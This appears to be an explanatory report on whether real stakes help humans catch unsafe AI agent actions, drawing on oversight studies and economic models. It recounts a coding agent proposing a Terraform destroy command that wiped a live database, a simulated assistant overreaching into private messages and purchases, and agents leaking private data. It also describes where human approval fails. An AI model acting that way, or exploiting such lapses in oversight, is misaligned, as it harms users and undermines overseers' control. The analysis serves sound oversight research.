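# Do real stakes change how well humans catch unsafe AI actions?

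## What does it mean for an overseer to have something at stake?

Stakes are whatever the overseer, or someone else, gains or loses depending on the overseer's decision. In human oversight of AI agents, the overseer is the person who checks what an agent does and can approve, block or correct its actions. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. An action is unsafe if it would cause harm or go beyond what the user authorised. Much of what researchers know about overseers comes from experiments whose participants lose nothing when they let an unsafe action through. People who oversee agents at work often do have something to lose, for themselves or for others, so the experimental results may not apply to them.

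Suppose a coding agent has prepared a command that will delete a database, and it asks a developer to approve or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval this way by default until the company changed the setting on several plans in 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who, after enough clicking, stopped paying close attention to what they approved. The developer could see the same prompt, with the same right answer, in two different situations. In the first, she is taking part in a study for a fixed fee, and no command will run whatever she clicks. In the second, the database is live and belongs to the company she works for.

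Each half of the example has a real counterpart. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. They blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases. They approved it in the other 910, which did no damage because the test changed only the text of the prompt, not the underlying command.

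In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes a real case. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what already exists. The record was on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it. During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive containing the old record, which described his live course platform. It then proposed a "destroy" command as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev mentions no approval prompt. He saw the proposal, thought it was logical and did not intervene. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' submissions, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving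 copy and restored it a day later.

### Kinds of stake, and who bears them

The tester and Grigorev differ in more than the size of the possible loss. The kinds of stake below differ in what depends on the overseer's decision and in who is affected by the outcome.

| Kind of stake | What hangs on the decision | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nobody |
| Flat pay | Nothing; the fee is the same either way | Nobody |
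| Performance pay | A bonus for correct decisions, a deduction for wrong ones, or both | The overseer, up to a sum the experimenter chose |
| Own property | The overseer's data, money or working time | The overseer |
| Harm to others | Other people's data, money or safety | Customers, students or strangers, who seldom know a decision took place |
| Answering for the decision | Having to justify it to an employer, a client, a court or the public | The overseer, through job, reputation or liability |

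Flat pay is strictly not a stake, because it does not vary with the decision. It gets people to take part, and it may also make some of them more diligent, because they feel they owe the researcher honest work or hope to be invited back. Performance pay does depend on the decision, but the experimenter usually supplies the money, so participants who do badly earn less without losing any money of their own.

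Outside the laboratory, the different kinds of stakes tend to occur together. Grigorev stood to lose his own platform, and he now pays about 10% more for cloud services because he upgraded his support contract that night. His students would have borne much of the loss. He was already thinking through a recovery plan for the current course, but the records of older courses would have been lost permanently. He also had to answer for what happened. He wrote publicly that the incident was his fault, and about three weeks after the deletion, Fortune (2026) brought the story to a much wider readership.

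Caution also has a downside, which the overseer usually feels immediately. Grigorev had put the new website into the same infrastructure as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent's output recommended keeping them apart. An overseer who blocks a harmless command will lose a few minutes, while one who approves commands with little scrutiny will usually lose nothing but will, in rare cases, lose a great deal or cause someone else to.

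### Why economists pay for performance and psychologists often do not

Performance pay is a stake that researchers can set precisely, but psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether to use it. In *Experimental practices in economics*, Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) reviewed ten years of a leading journal on decision making and identified 186 studies in which payment would have made sense. Of these, 48 (26%) used financial incentives. The share fell to 22% without the studies that had an economist among the authors, and to 15% without those by four psychologists known for paying their participants. By contrast, Hertwig and Ortmann cite a search of the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 that found no published experiments without performance pay.

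Economists assume that mental effort is scarce, so participants who earn nothing by thinking hard have little reason to do so. Money is a practical reward because experimenters can measure it, nearly everyone wants it, and participants don't tire of it over an afternoon. Hertwig and Ortmann give what they call arguably the most important reason for paying participants, which is that most economics experiments test theories about people who maximise a payoff and therefore need a payoff. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, traces the custom to early work by the psychologist Sidney Siegel, who found with a colleague in 1959 that participants made more correct predictions in a guessing task when more money depended on them. The economist Vernon Smith, inspired by Siegel's work, set out the theory behind the custom in 1976. He granted that participants can play a role for imaginary profits, but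 he thought the resulting motives "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs".

Psychologists also have reasons for their habit of not tying pay to performance. They seldom work from one theory that defines the best possible choice, and in some of their fields the correct answer is in dispute. They also tend to assume that participants are cooperative and want to do well, which would make a bonus unnecessary. Disputed answers are mostly not a problem in oversight studies, at least when the researcher planted the unsafe action and so knows which one it is. The assumption about willing participants is still a problem, because someone may sincerely want to do well in a study and still read the fortieth command less carefully than she would if the database were hers. Whether paying people changes how they perform is a separate empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

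### When a payment governs behaviour

Smith worked out the conditions that must hold for a payment to control what participants do. His idea, called induced value, is that an experimenter can give an otherwise worthless action a known value by promising money for it.

First, participants must want more of the reward. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) requires that, in a costless choice between two options that differ only in how much reward they yield, a person always takes the larger. If action *a* earns an amount of money *M(a)*, and the value *u* that a participant places on money always rises with *M*, then the action that maximises *u(M(a))* also maximises *M(a)*. The experimenter can therefore predict the choice without finding out how much each participant cares about money.

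The reward must also depend on what participants do, in a way they know and understand, which economists call salience. Healy (2026), in the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods*, gives the show-up fee as an example of a payment that is not salient, and Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, treat participation fees the same way. Flat pay is therefore not salient, and a generous bonus may not be either if the study conceals what it measures. For example, a tester who doesn't know that one of the prompts is a trap cannot connect any money to their click on that prompt.

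Finally, the reward must outweigh the participant's other motives, a condition called dominance. Thinking is tiring and clicking is dull, so Smith replaces *u(M)* with *U(M, E)*, where *E* is the effort needed to earn the money. In his market experiments he added a commission of five cents per trade to make trading worth the trouble. Dominance can be hard to achieve in oversight. Suppose participants earn a $1 bonus for each unsafe command they block, one command in a hundred is unsafe, and careful reading raises the chance of catching it from 20% to 80%. Reading a command carefully then earns an extra 0.01 × 0.6 × $1, or 0.6 cents, on average. At half a minute per command, that comes to 72 cents an hour, which a sensible participant might ignore even though the bonus is salient.

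Cox and Sadiraj note that Smith credited salience and dominance to another economist, Louis Wilde. These conditions concern payments in a laboratory, but they also help explain the Terraform case. Grigorev's loss depended on his decision and was far larger than any bonus, but he didn't know about the connection because he believed the command would remove duplicates. The stake was therefore not salient in the economists' sense. One could object that he knew live systems shared the same setup and might have checked for that reason alone. Even so, the case fits a distinction that Cox and Sadiraj draw for experiments. Larger payoffs may prompt a lazy or distracted participant to understand the task better, but they may do nothing for one who wrongly believes she already understands it.

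One of the two further entries on Smith's full list is privacy, which means that participants see only their own payoffs, so that envy or generosity towards others does not interfere. That suits an experiment on markets, but in an experiment on oversight it would remove harm to others, one of the stakes that matter most. Healy asks his students, as an open question, whether experimenters should want to rule out motives like envy and generosity. Gneezy argues that concern for other people, or satisfaction in doing a task well, can override the payment altogether. An overseer who guards strangers' data carefully for no reward is a problem for a theory of induced value, but a study of oversight ought to measure that care as well.

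The last entry, parallelism, is the claim that laboratory results apply outside the laboratory wherever similar conditions prevail. Smith wrote that without field data suggesting a difference, the complaint that an experiment is unrealistic is "pure speculation". Healy says only that experimenters cannot guarantee parallelism and that their results are at least worth considering in the field. For unpaid studies of oversight, the dispute is over whether stakes are among the conditions that must be similar.

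### Measuring how well an overseer does

We need more than a count of caught actions to tell whether stakes make an overseer better at catching unsafe ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. The prevalence is the share of all reviewed actions that are unsafe, here 1%. The detection rate is the share of the 10 unsafe actions that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of the 990 safe actions that she wrongly blocks.

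These rates depend on two quantities that nobody can observe directly, the overseer's sensitivity and her criterion. In signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of such decisions, each action arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Unsafe actions arouse more on average, but suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and the two curves overlap. Sensitivity is how well she can tell unsafe actions from safe ones, regardless of how readily she blocks. Psychologists write it *d′* and measure it as the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is how much suspicion she needs before she blocks, measured here in standard deviations above the average for safe actions. If the two curves have the same width, *d′* equals *z*(detection rate) minus *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard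 bell curve.

| Overseer | Unsafe actions blocked (of 10) | Safe actions blocked (of 990) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Criterion | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 66 | 50% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| More suspicious | 8 | 253 | 80% | 25.6% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| More discerning | 8 | 66 | 80% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Judged by detection rate alone, the more suspicious overseer has improved a great deal on the baseline. Yet she tells safe from unsafe no better than before. She has lowered her bar, and for three more catches she blocks 187 more safe actions. Of her 261 blocks only 8 are right, about 3%, against 7% for the baseline overseer. The more discerning overseer makes the same eight catches with no extra false alarms. (In a single run of ten unsafe actions, a gap between five and eight could easily be luck; the figures stand for long-run rates.)

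Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Someone who approves every action catches no unsafe ones but decides correctly 990 times out of 1,000, more often than any of the three overseers in the table.

Stakes could change an overseer's criterion (how readily she blocks commands) or her sensitivity (how well she tells dangerous commands from safe ones). A developer who fears for her database may refuse more often, since payoffs can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Or she may read commands that she would otherwise have skimmed, and notice differences she used to miss. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that detection rate alone doesn't show whether they failed to recognise the danger or felt some doubt and approved anyway. To separate the two, a researcher also has to count the safe actions that the same people block under the same stakes.

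## How often do people catch unsafe AI actions when nothing real is at stake?

In recent studies where a miss had no consequences, people caught between about one in seven and about six in ten of the unsafe or faulty outputs an AI system showed them. The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful. Some participants encountered a single dangerous command in the middle of other work, while others had several minutes to examine each finished answer and knew it might be wrong.

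### One dangerous command in a long session

The lowest catch rate is 13.6% (143 of 1,053), from Anthropic's test of permission prompts. A research vendor recruited the paid testers for a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it, not on their own projects. Testers who saw the unsafe command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

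The difference may well arise because approving becomes a habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers. Without it, we can't tell whether they struggled to recognize dangerous commands or were just reluctant to block anything. (Users approve 97% of prompts in real use, but that figure comes from different people doing different work.) A detection rate of 13.6% has a *z* value of −1.10. If the testers also blocked one safe command in a thousand (*z* = −3.09), their sensitivity would be about 2.0, which is quite good, and their problem would be a criterion so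 high that they hardly ever blocked anything. If they instead blocked one safe command in ten (*z* = −1.28), their sensitivity would be about 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Making them more suspicious would help in the first case but would mostly stop harmless work in the second.

A tester could also have recognised the command as destructive but approved it because the environment was disposable and her job was to finish the session. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

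Anthropic published the result in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky ones, reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier let through. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this contrast because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. That is no reason to doubt that testers blocked 143 commands, but Anthropic chose what to compare, and comparing detection rates alone favours whichever reviewer blocks more. The post still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which the testers never faced.

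### Actions that nobody asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a much higher detection rate among people with no professional software background. Yan recruited 113 of them through UserTesting, a site that pays people to try out products, and each received $10 for about 11 minutes. They supervised a simulated assistant, which used no real accounts, through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

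In one of three groups, 34 participants decided on each action individually. They caught about 60% of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, which implies a false alarm rate of about 6%. Together, those rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8. This figure is rough because it pools different people and very different actions, but the participants could clearly tell much of the overreach from the assigned work. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

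Their answers varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not call for but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the share of overreach let through falls from 40% to 32%. Only seven participants let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whatever the participant thought of it, so some of the "misses" may reflect preferences. Participants also had nothing at stake when they allowed an action, since they did not pay for the lounge pass and the bank transactions that the assistant read were not theirs.

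The way the system asked for permission also mattered. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. In 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions it asked about. Their blocking rate for overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action from the start, for the same $10. Yan added some rule-writers later without random assignment, but the gap was no smaller among randomly assigned participants. Participants reported a high degree of control under every design.

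People may be especially likely to let private information through when the text around it reads well. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people in the United States to write a message or post, such as a reply to a mother asking about work. They then compared it with an agent's version, which revealed something that should have stayed private in that situation. Nearly half (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Disclosure of information that participants later rated as harmful to reveal rose from 15.7% in their own drafts to 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's version counts as accepting it, and to 55.0% if "both are good" also counts.

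The researchers did not mention privacy until the comparison was over, and the secrets were synthetic. Participants who left a secret out of their own draft seemed able to keep it, so inability does not fully explain why they accepted the agent's version, although a short draft may also omit a secret by accident. People also make the opposite mistake of sharing too little. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 online participants train an imagined personal assistant to share data. Granting too much and too little were both common, although the researchers had warned participants that some of the assistant's tools might be dishonest.

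Supervisors did better on web pages built to manipulate visitors, for instance with preset consent or confusing wording. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) paid 22 people $25 an hour to complete eight tasks alone and watch recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, completing eight others. All the personal data were fictional, and the researchers did not reveal what they were studying. Letting a recording run counted as approval and skipping it as refusal. People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 pages, equally often on four and less often on two. On a page with preset consent, the avoidance rate was 33% for people working alone and 80% for supervisors.

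The supervisors' success was partly due to Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues ran it without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 pages and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five pages, where the outcome depended most on the person, supervisors avoided the manipulation in 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25% of cases. Only about 11 people saw each page in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

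The supervisors also sometimes avoided manipulation without noticing it. Many stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and supervisors reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than people working alone. Several looked only at the item or tab that the agent had chosen. Stopping was an effective defence, but they lost nothing by doing it. Someone who really wanted the product would have had to go back and buy it herself, so she might have been slower to stop. The lack of real consequences can therefore make overseers look better as well as worse.

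### Checking finished work

Overseers who review finished work have more time, but they can still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. In one of these two tasks, the code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges, which could cost a real customer money. The participants, who were compensated for their time, resolved the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

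They missed the rest even though the programmer went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases the extra work examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, in 35 it produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 the programmer understood that evidence. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came from extra checks that didn't examine a relevant risk. For instance, rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the billing defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

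Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. The longer time includes repairing the defect, and anyone who spotted one had a reason to keep working, so the difference doesn't show that trying harder would have caught more defects. Success also rose with skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

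Few programmers who failed thought they needed to look again. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown participants how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant said the feedback had made her suspect a trap, which helps in an experiment but is not how developers normally approach their work. The effect of an obvious failure also seems to have faded quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure is based on only six people.

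A better display of the agent's work does not necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers that a web agent had found. The employees had to imagine that the questions were their own. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the agent's ordinary log and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

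The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that this small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, but they give no sign that the new display made people better at finding mistakes.

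Experienced professionals can also miss errors that are easy to check. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece one invented case each. In each case, a student had received 5 out of 10 for five answers, each already labelled as correct or incorrect. The work deserved either 8 or 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had set the grade, and others read that an AI system had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the deserved grade.

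When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the fair grade if they believed the original came from an AI system rather than a colleague. That estimate adjusts for differences between teachers; the unadjusted average gaps were 1.59 points for AI and 1.39 for a colleague, about 14% apart. When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says teachers were less likely to correct the AI's harsh grades, but the main measure was the size of the remaining error, so the result can't be compared with Anthropic's 13.6% detection rate. Even teachers reviewing a colleague's harsh grade, with the marked answers in front of them, ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Some may have done so deliberately, since several commented that a grade should reflect a child's circumstances.

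### What the participants stood to lose

Performance pay is fairly common in the wider research on people who make decisions with AI advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies published up to November 2023. Their participants were crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. Of these studies, 83 report base pay, 52 report a bonus, and eight don't mention payment. Most bonuses rewarded performance, usually accuracy, but some went to anyone who finished an extra survey and others depended partly on luck.

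The payments were small, and researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts. One study paid five cents for each correctly labelled review, and another paid $5 to participants who got more than 65% of their answers right. A few also penalized mistakes. In one, participants gained five cents for a right prediction and lost two for a wrong one. Some researchers wrote that their bonuses were meant to "simulate stakes", but only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how payment might have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues found that the few experiments that varied payment had conflicting results.

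The supervision studies tied pay to performance even less. For example, €0.50 went to charity for each survey the teachers completed, whatever grade they gave.

| Study | Payment | What followed from a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers; no bonus mentioned | The original command ran, not the dangerous one |
| Yan | $10 | The simulated day went on |
| Tang and colleagues | $25 an hour | The recording played on |
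| Dissanayake and colleagues | Compensation for time | Participants saw the result after the round |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Company employees; no bonus mentioned | A wrong answer to an imagined request stood |
| Goulas and colleagues | €0.50 to charity per survey | No student received the grade |

Many people say they would behave differently if more depended on the outcome. Before their programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, likewise found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels. One of the 36 programmers said that the experimental tasks "felt low stakes"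 and did not seem to need as much effort.

These remarks are a reason to suspect that people work more carefully when the stakes are real than they did in the experiments. But the remarks are weak evidence of how much people would catch, because people are poor judges of their own checking. Most of the programmers who missed a defect were sure they had met every requirement.

No participant in any of these studies stood to suffer from missing an unsafe action, and blocking too much had no consequences either. For example, refusing the airport ride in Yan's scripted day did not make anyone miss a flight. Some participants may therefore have been more careless than they would be at work, and others more willing to refuse, but the detection rates don't show which tendency was stronger.

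## Why might stakes improve detection, and when should they fail to?

Higher stakes can make an overseer work harder, but this catches more unsafe actions only if she knows what to look for and the task lets her find it. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, describe this with three terms from economics. Labour is the mental effort a person puts in. Capital is what she already knows how to do, such as designing a good test. Production is how a particular task turns effort and skill into results. They used this framework to interpret 74 experiments on payment, in which more money sometimes helped, often made no difference and occasionally did harm.

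Capital (knowing what to test) can replace labour (effort spent testing). In Dissanayake and colleagues' billing task, a programmer who thought of testing a refund could expose the hidden defect at once, while someone who didn't could enter ordinary charges all afternoon without finding it.

Stakes can make people try harder at once, but they improve skill slowly, because useful skill takes days or years to build. A laboratory session lasts one to three hours, so Camerer and Hogarth think that experiments may understate what incentives do at work, where people can take classes, ask for advice and practise. If so, the risk of losing a real job might improve oversight more than any bonus in a study. But Camerer and Hogarth also doubt that incentives do much without feedback on earlier decisions, and overseers may get very little. For example, if an overseer approves an action that leaks private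 data, the leak may go unnoticed for months or forever.

### When is a check worth the trouble?

Suppose an action is unsafe with probability *p*, and a check would reveal the danger with probability *d*. Blocking an unsafe action saves the overseer a loss *L*, and the check costs her *c* in time and effort. If she approves without looking, her expected loss is *pL*. If she checks first, she still misses a share 1 − *d* of the unsafe actions, so her expected cost is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

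*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one action in a thousand is unsafe (*p* = 0.001), a check catches 80% of unsafe actions (*d* = 0.8), and each check costs $0.50, which is half a minute for a reviewer who values her time at $60 an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if the loss from an unsafe action exceeds 0.50 / (0.001 × 0.8) = $625. If the only stake is a $1 bonus for each catch, a check is worth less than a tenth of a cent to her, so the bonus should not lead her to check.

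Bearing part of a much larger loss may not be enough to make someone check either. If an unsafe action would cost a company $50,000, a check that costs 50 cents is worth $40 to the company on average. An employee who would bear 1% of the loss stands to lose $500, so the check is worth 40 cents to her and she skips it. She would need to bear more than 1.25% of the loss for the check to be worth more than it costs. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011) studied a similar problem, limited liability, in which a person's losses are capped however great the damage. They found that it reduces how much information people process, particularly about very bad and very unlikely events.

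An overseer's behaviour depends on what they believe *p*, *d* and *L* to be. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees checked an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Each success had presumably lowered the interviewee's estimate of *p*, perhaps correctly. Another interviewee knew that accepting work unread was a bad idea and did it anyway, calling it "more of a discipline problem". The inequality doesn't account for people who think a check is worthwhile and still don't make it.

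A safer agent can cause more damage. Suppose *L* is $1,000 and *p* is 0.001. A check is then worth 80 cents, so the overseer makes it, and the unsafe actions she still misses cause an average of 20 cents of damage per action reviewed. If a safer agent halves *p*, a check is worth only 40 cents, so she stops checking, and the average damage rises to 50 cents. She is better off overall because she saves the effort of checking, but anyone else harmed by the unsafe actions is worse off.

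*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a fuller version in which a worker chooses how much effort *s* to put into checking. In one form of the model, her chance of finding an error is 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *α* measures her skill at checking. Each additional bit of effort raises that chance by less than the one before. If the expected benefit does not justify even the first bit, she does not check at all. A skilled worker may therefore find checking worthwhile when a less skilled worker with the same stakes does not. The paper also finds that a more capable AI system can lead weak checkers to delegate work they would have done better themselves.

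They illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 fully right alone, the AI system got 14, and the clinician with the AI system's help got 15. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician found only about 9.3% of the AI system's errors. This figure is inferred from one person, but it suggests how low *d* can be. Replacing 0.8 with 0.093 in the example above raises the loss at which checking pays from $625 to about $5,400.

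People on flat pay in Yan's study still blocked many of the overreaching actions, although the inequality, taken literally, predicts that nobody checks anything when *L* is zero. People evidently value doing a task well. If we call that value *w*, the condition for checking becomes *p* × *d* × *L* + *w* > *c*. Camerer and Hogarth point out that volunteers for experiments are probably more motivated than most people, so their *w* may be unusually high and extra money may add little.

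The inequality also assumes that people calculate risk dispassionately. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) summarises evidence that people overweight small stated probabilities and feel losses more keenly than gains. Both tendencies would lead an overseer who knows the odds to check more often than the inequality predicts.

### Accepting an answer or working it out

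Sometimes the overseer's alternative to accepting an AI system's answer is to solve the problem herself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, build on an earlier model of this choice. Let *P*_AI be the probability that the AI system's answer is right and *P*_H the probability that the person would be right on her own. A right answer earns her *γ*, a wrong one costs her *β*, and working out the answer takes effort worth *λ*. Accepting the AI system's answer gives her *P*_AI × *γ* − (1 − *P*_AI) × *β* on average. Solving the problem gives her the same expression with *P*_H in place of *P*_AI, minus *λ*. She does better by accepting when

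*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

The last term is the bias towards accepting. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time and the effort of thinking is worth $0.50 to her. If *γ* and *β* are $1 each, the bias is 0.50/2 = 0.25, so she accepts answers from a system that is right as little as 65% of the time. If *γ* and *β* add up to $50, the bias falls to 0.01, and she accepts only if the system is right at least 89% of the time. Larger stakes shrink the bias further, but it reaches zero only if thinking takes no effort.

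Rearranging the condition shows that solving the problem is worthwhile when (*P*_H − *P*_AI) × (*γ* + *β*) > *λ*. This has the same form as the checking inequality, with the person's advantage over the AI system in place of *p* × *d*. If the AI system is more accurate, that advantage is negative, and no stake makes it sensible for her to substitute her own answer. Higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance only on problems where the person is more accurate than the AI system.

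Holstein and colleagues assume that the person knows how accurate the AI system is. If she thinks it is right 95% of the time but the true figure is 70%, she will keep accepting its answers however high the stakes are, unless the stakes also make her question her estimate. They describe overreliance as a consequence of incentives and tested a bonus for correct independent answers as a remedy. But if a wrong answer harms only her, she may reasonably accept a slightly worse answer to save effort. This becomes a problem when wrong answers mainly harm other people.

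### How suspicious should an overseer be?

Payoffs should also affect how much evidence an overseer wants before she blocks. In signal detection theory, one can express the evidence about an action as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the action were unsafe than if it were safe. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the threshold that earns the most on average. In the terms used here, the overseer should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds

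((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With *p* = 0.01 and misses and false alarms equally bad, the threshold is 99. The evidence must be 99 times as probable if the action is dangerous as if it is safe, because safe actions are 99 times as common. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.99, and the overseer should block once the evidence is about equally probable either way. The table applies the formula to an overseer with a fixed sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.5, the same as the baseline overseer in the earlier example.

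| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 times | 9.9 | 22% | 1% |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 78% | 23% |
| 1,000 times | 0.099 | 99% | 79% |

An overseer who catches 1% of unsafe actions may therefore be as discerning as one who catches 99%, and each may be acting optimally given her payoffs. A study that pays the same amount for every correct decision makes the two mistakes equally costly, which gives participants a reason to approve nearly everything when unsafe actions are rare. If neither mistake costs anything, as in most of the unpaid studies, the formula gives no answer, and participants must decide for themselves how cautious to be.

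In practice, unsafe actions may be much rarer than one in a hundred. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that the targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks appear well below 1% of the time. If one action in a thousand were unsafe, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the threshold down to 1.

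Raising the penalties for misses and false alarms in the same proportion doesn't change the threshold. A developer who would be as sure to lose her job for delaying a release as for missing a dangerous command has more reason to read carefully, but no reason to become more suspicious. If only the penalty for misses rises, she should catch more unsafe actions and block more safe ones, with no change in sensitivity. This needn't take her more time, since Maniscalco and colleagues describe the threshold as largely under a person's control. However, Lynn and colleagues report that people in experiments do not easily adjust their threshold to the payoffs, so the shift may be smaller than the optimal shift given by the formula.

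### Buying attention

The table holds sensitivity fixed, but an overseer can improve hers, up to a point, by paying more attention. Economists call the study of this choice rational inattention. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the standard model, in which a person chooses what to attend to and how closely. She maximises her expected payoff minus *k* × *I*, where *I* is the average reduction in her uncertainty and *k* is the payoff she gives up per unit of that reduction. She increases her attention until the expected gain from a little more equals the payoff she would give up for it.

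Suppose a miss costs an overseer *M* and a false alarm costs her *F*. Her odds of blocking an action are the chance that she blocks it divided by the chance that she approves it. In the model, as long as she blocks some actions, her odds of blocking an unsafe action are e^((*M* + *F*)/*k*) times her odds of blocking a safe one. If *k* is $1, raising *M* + *F* from $2 to $4 raises that multiple from about 7 to about 55. Raising either cost therefore makes her better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, while her criterion depends on the balance between the two costs.

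But if she is confident enough that an action is safe, she may consider only approving it and give it no attention. With *k* and *F* at $1 and one unsafe action in a hundred, this happens whenever a miss costs less than about $4.15. Increases in the stakes that stay below that threshold have no effect. The dollar figure is not an estimate for real oversight, because people in the model can direct their attention very precisely, while a real overseer has to read a command before she knows whether it was worth reading.

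Rarity also affects how prepared people are when something goes wrong. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, model people who can process only limited information about what to do in different situations. These people divide their preparation so that the expected loss from a poor response, multiplied by the situation's probability, is the same for every situation. If a situation is 1,000 times rarer than the normal one, the loss when it occurs is therefore about 1,000 times larger. In this model, an overseer who handles everyday approvals well may have chosen to give almost no thought to the one that could delete a database.

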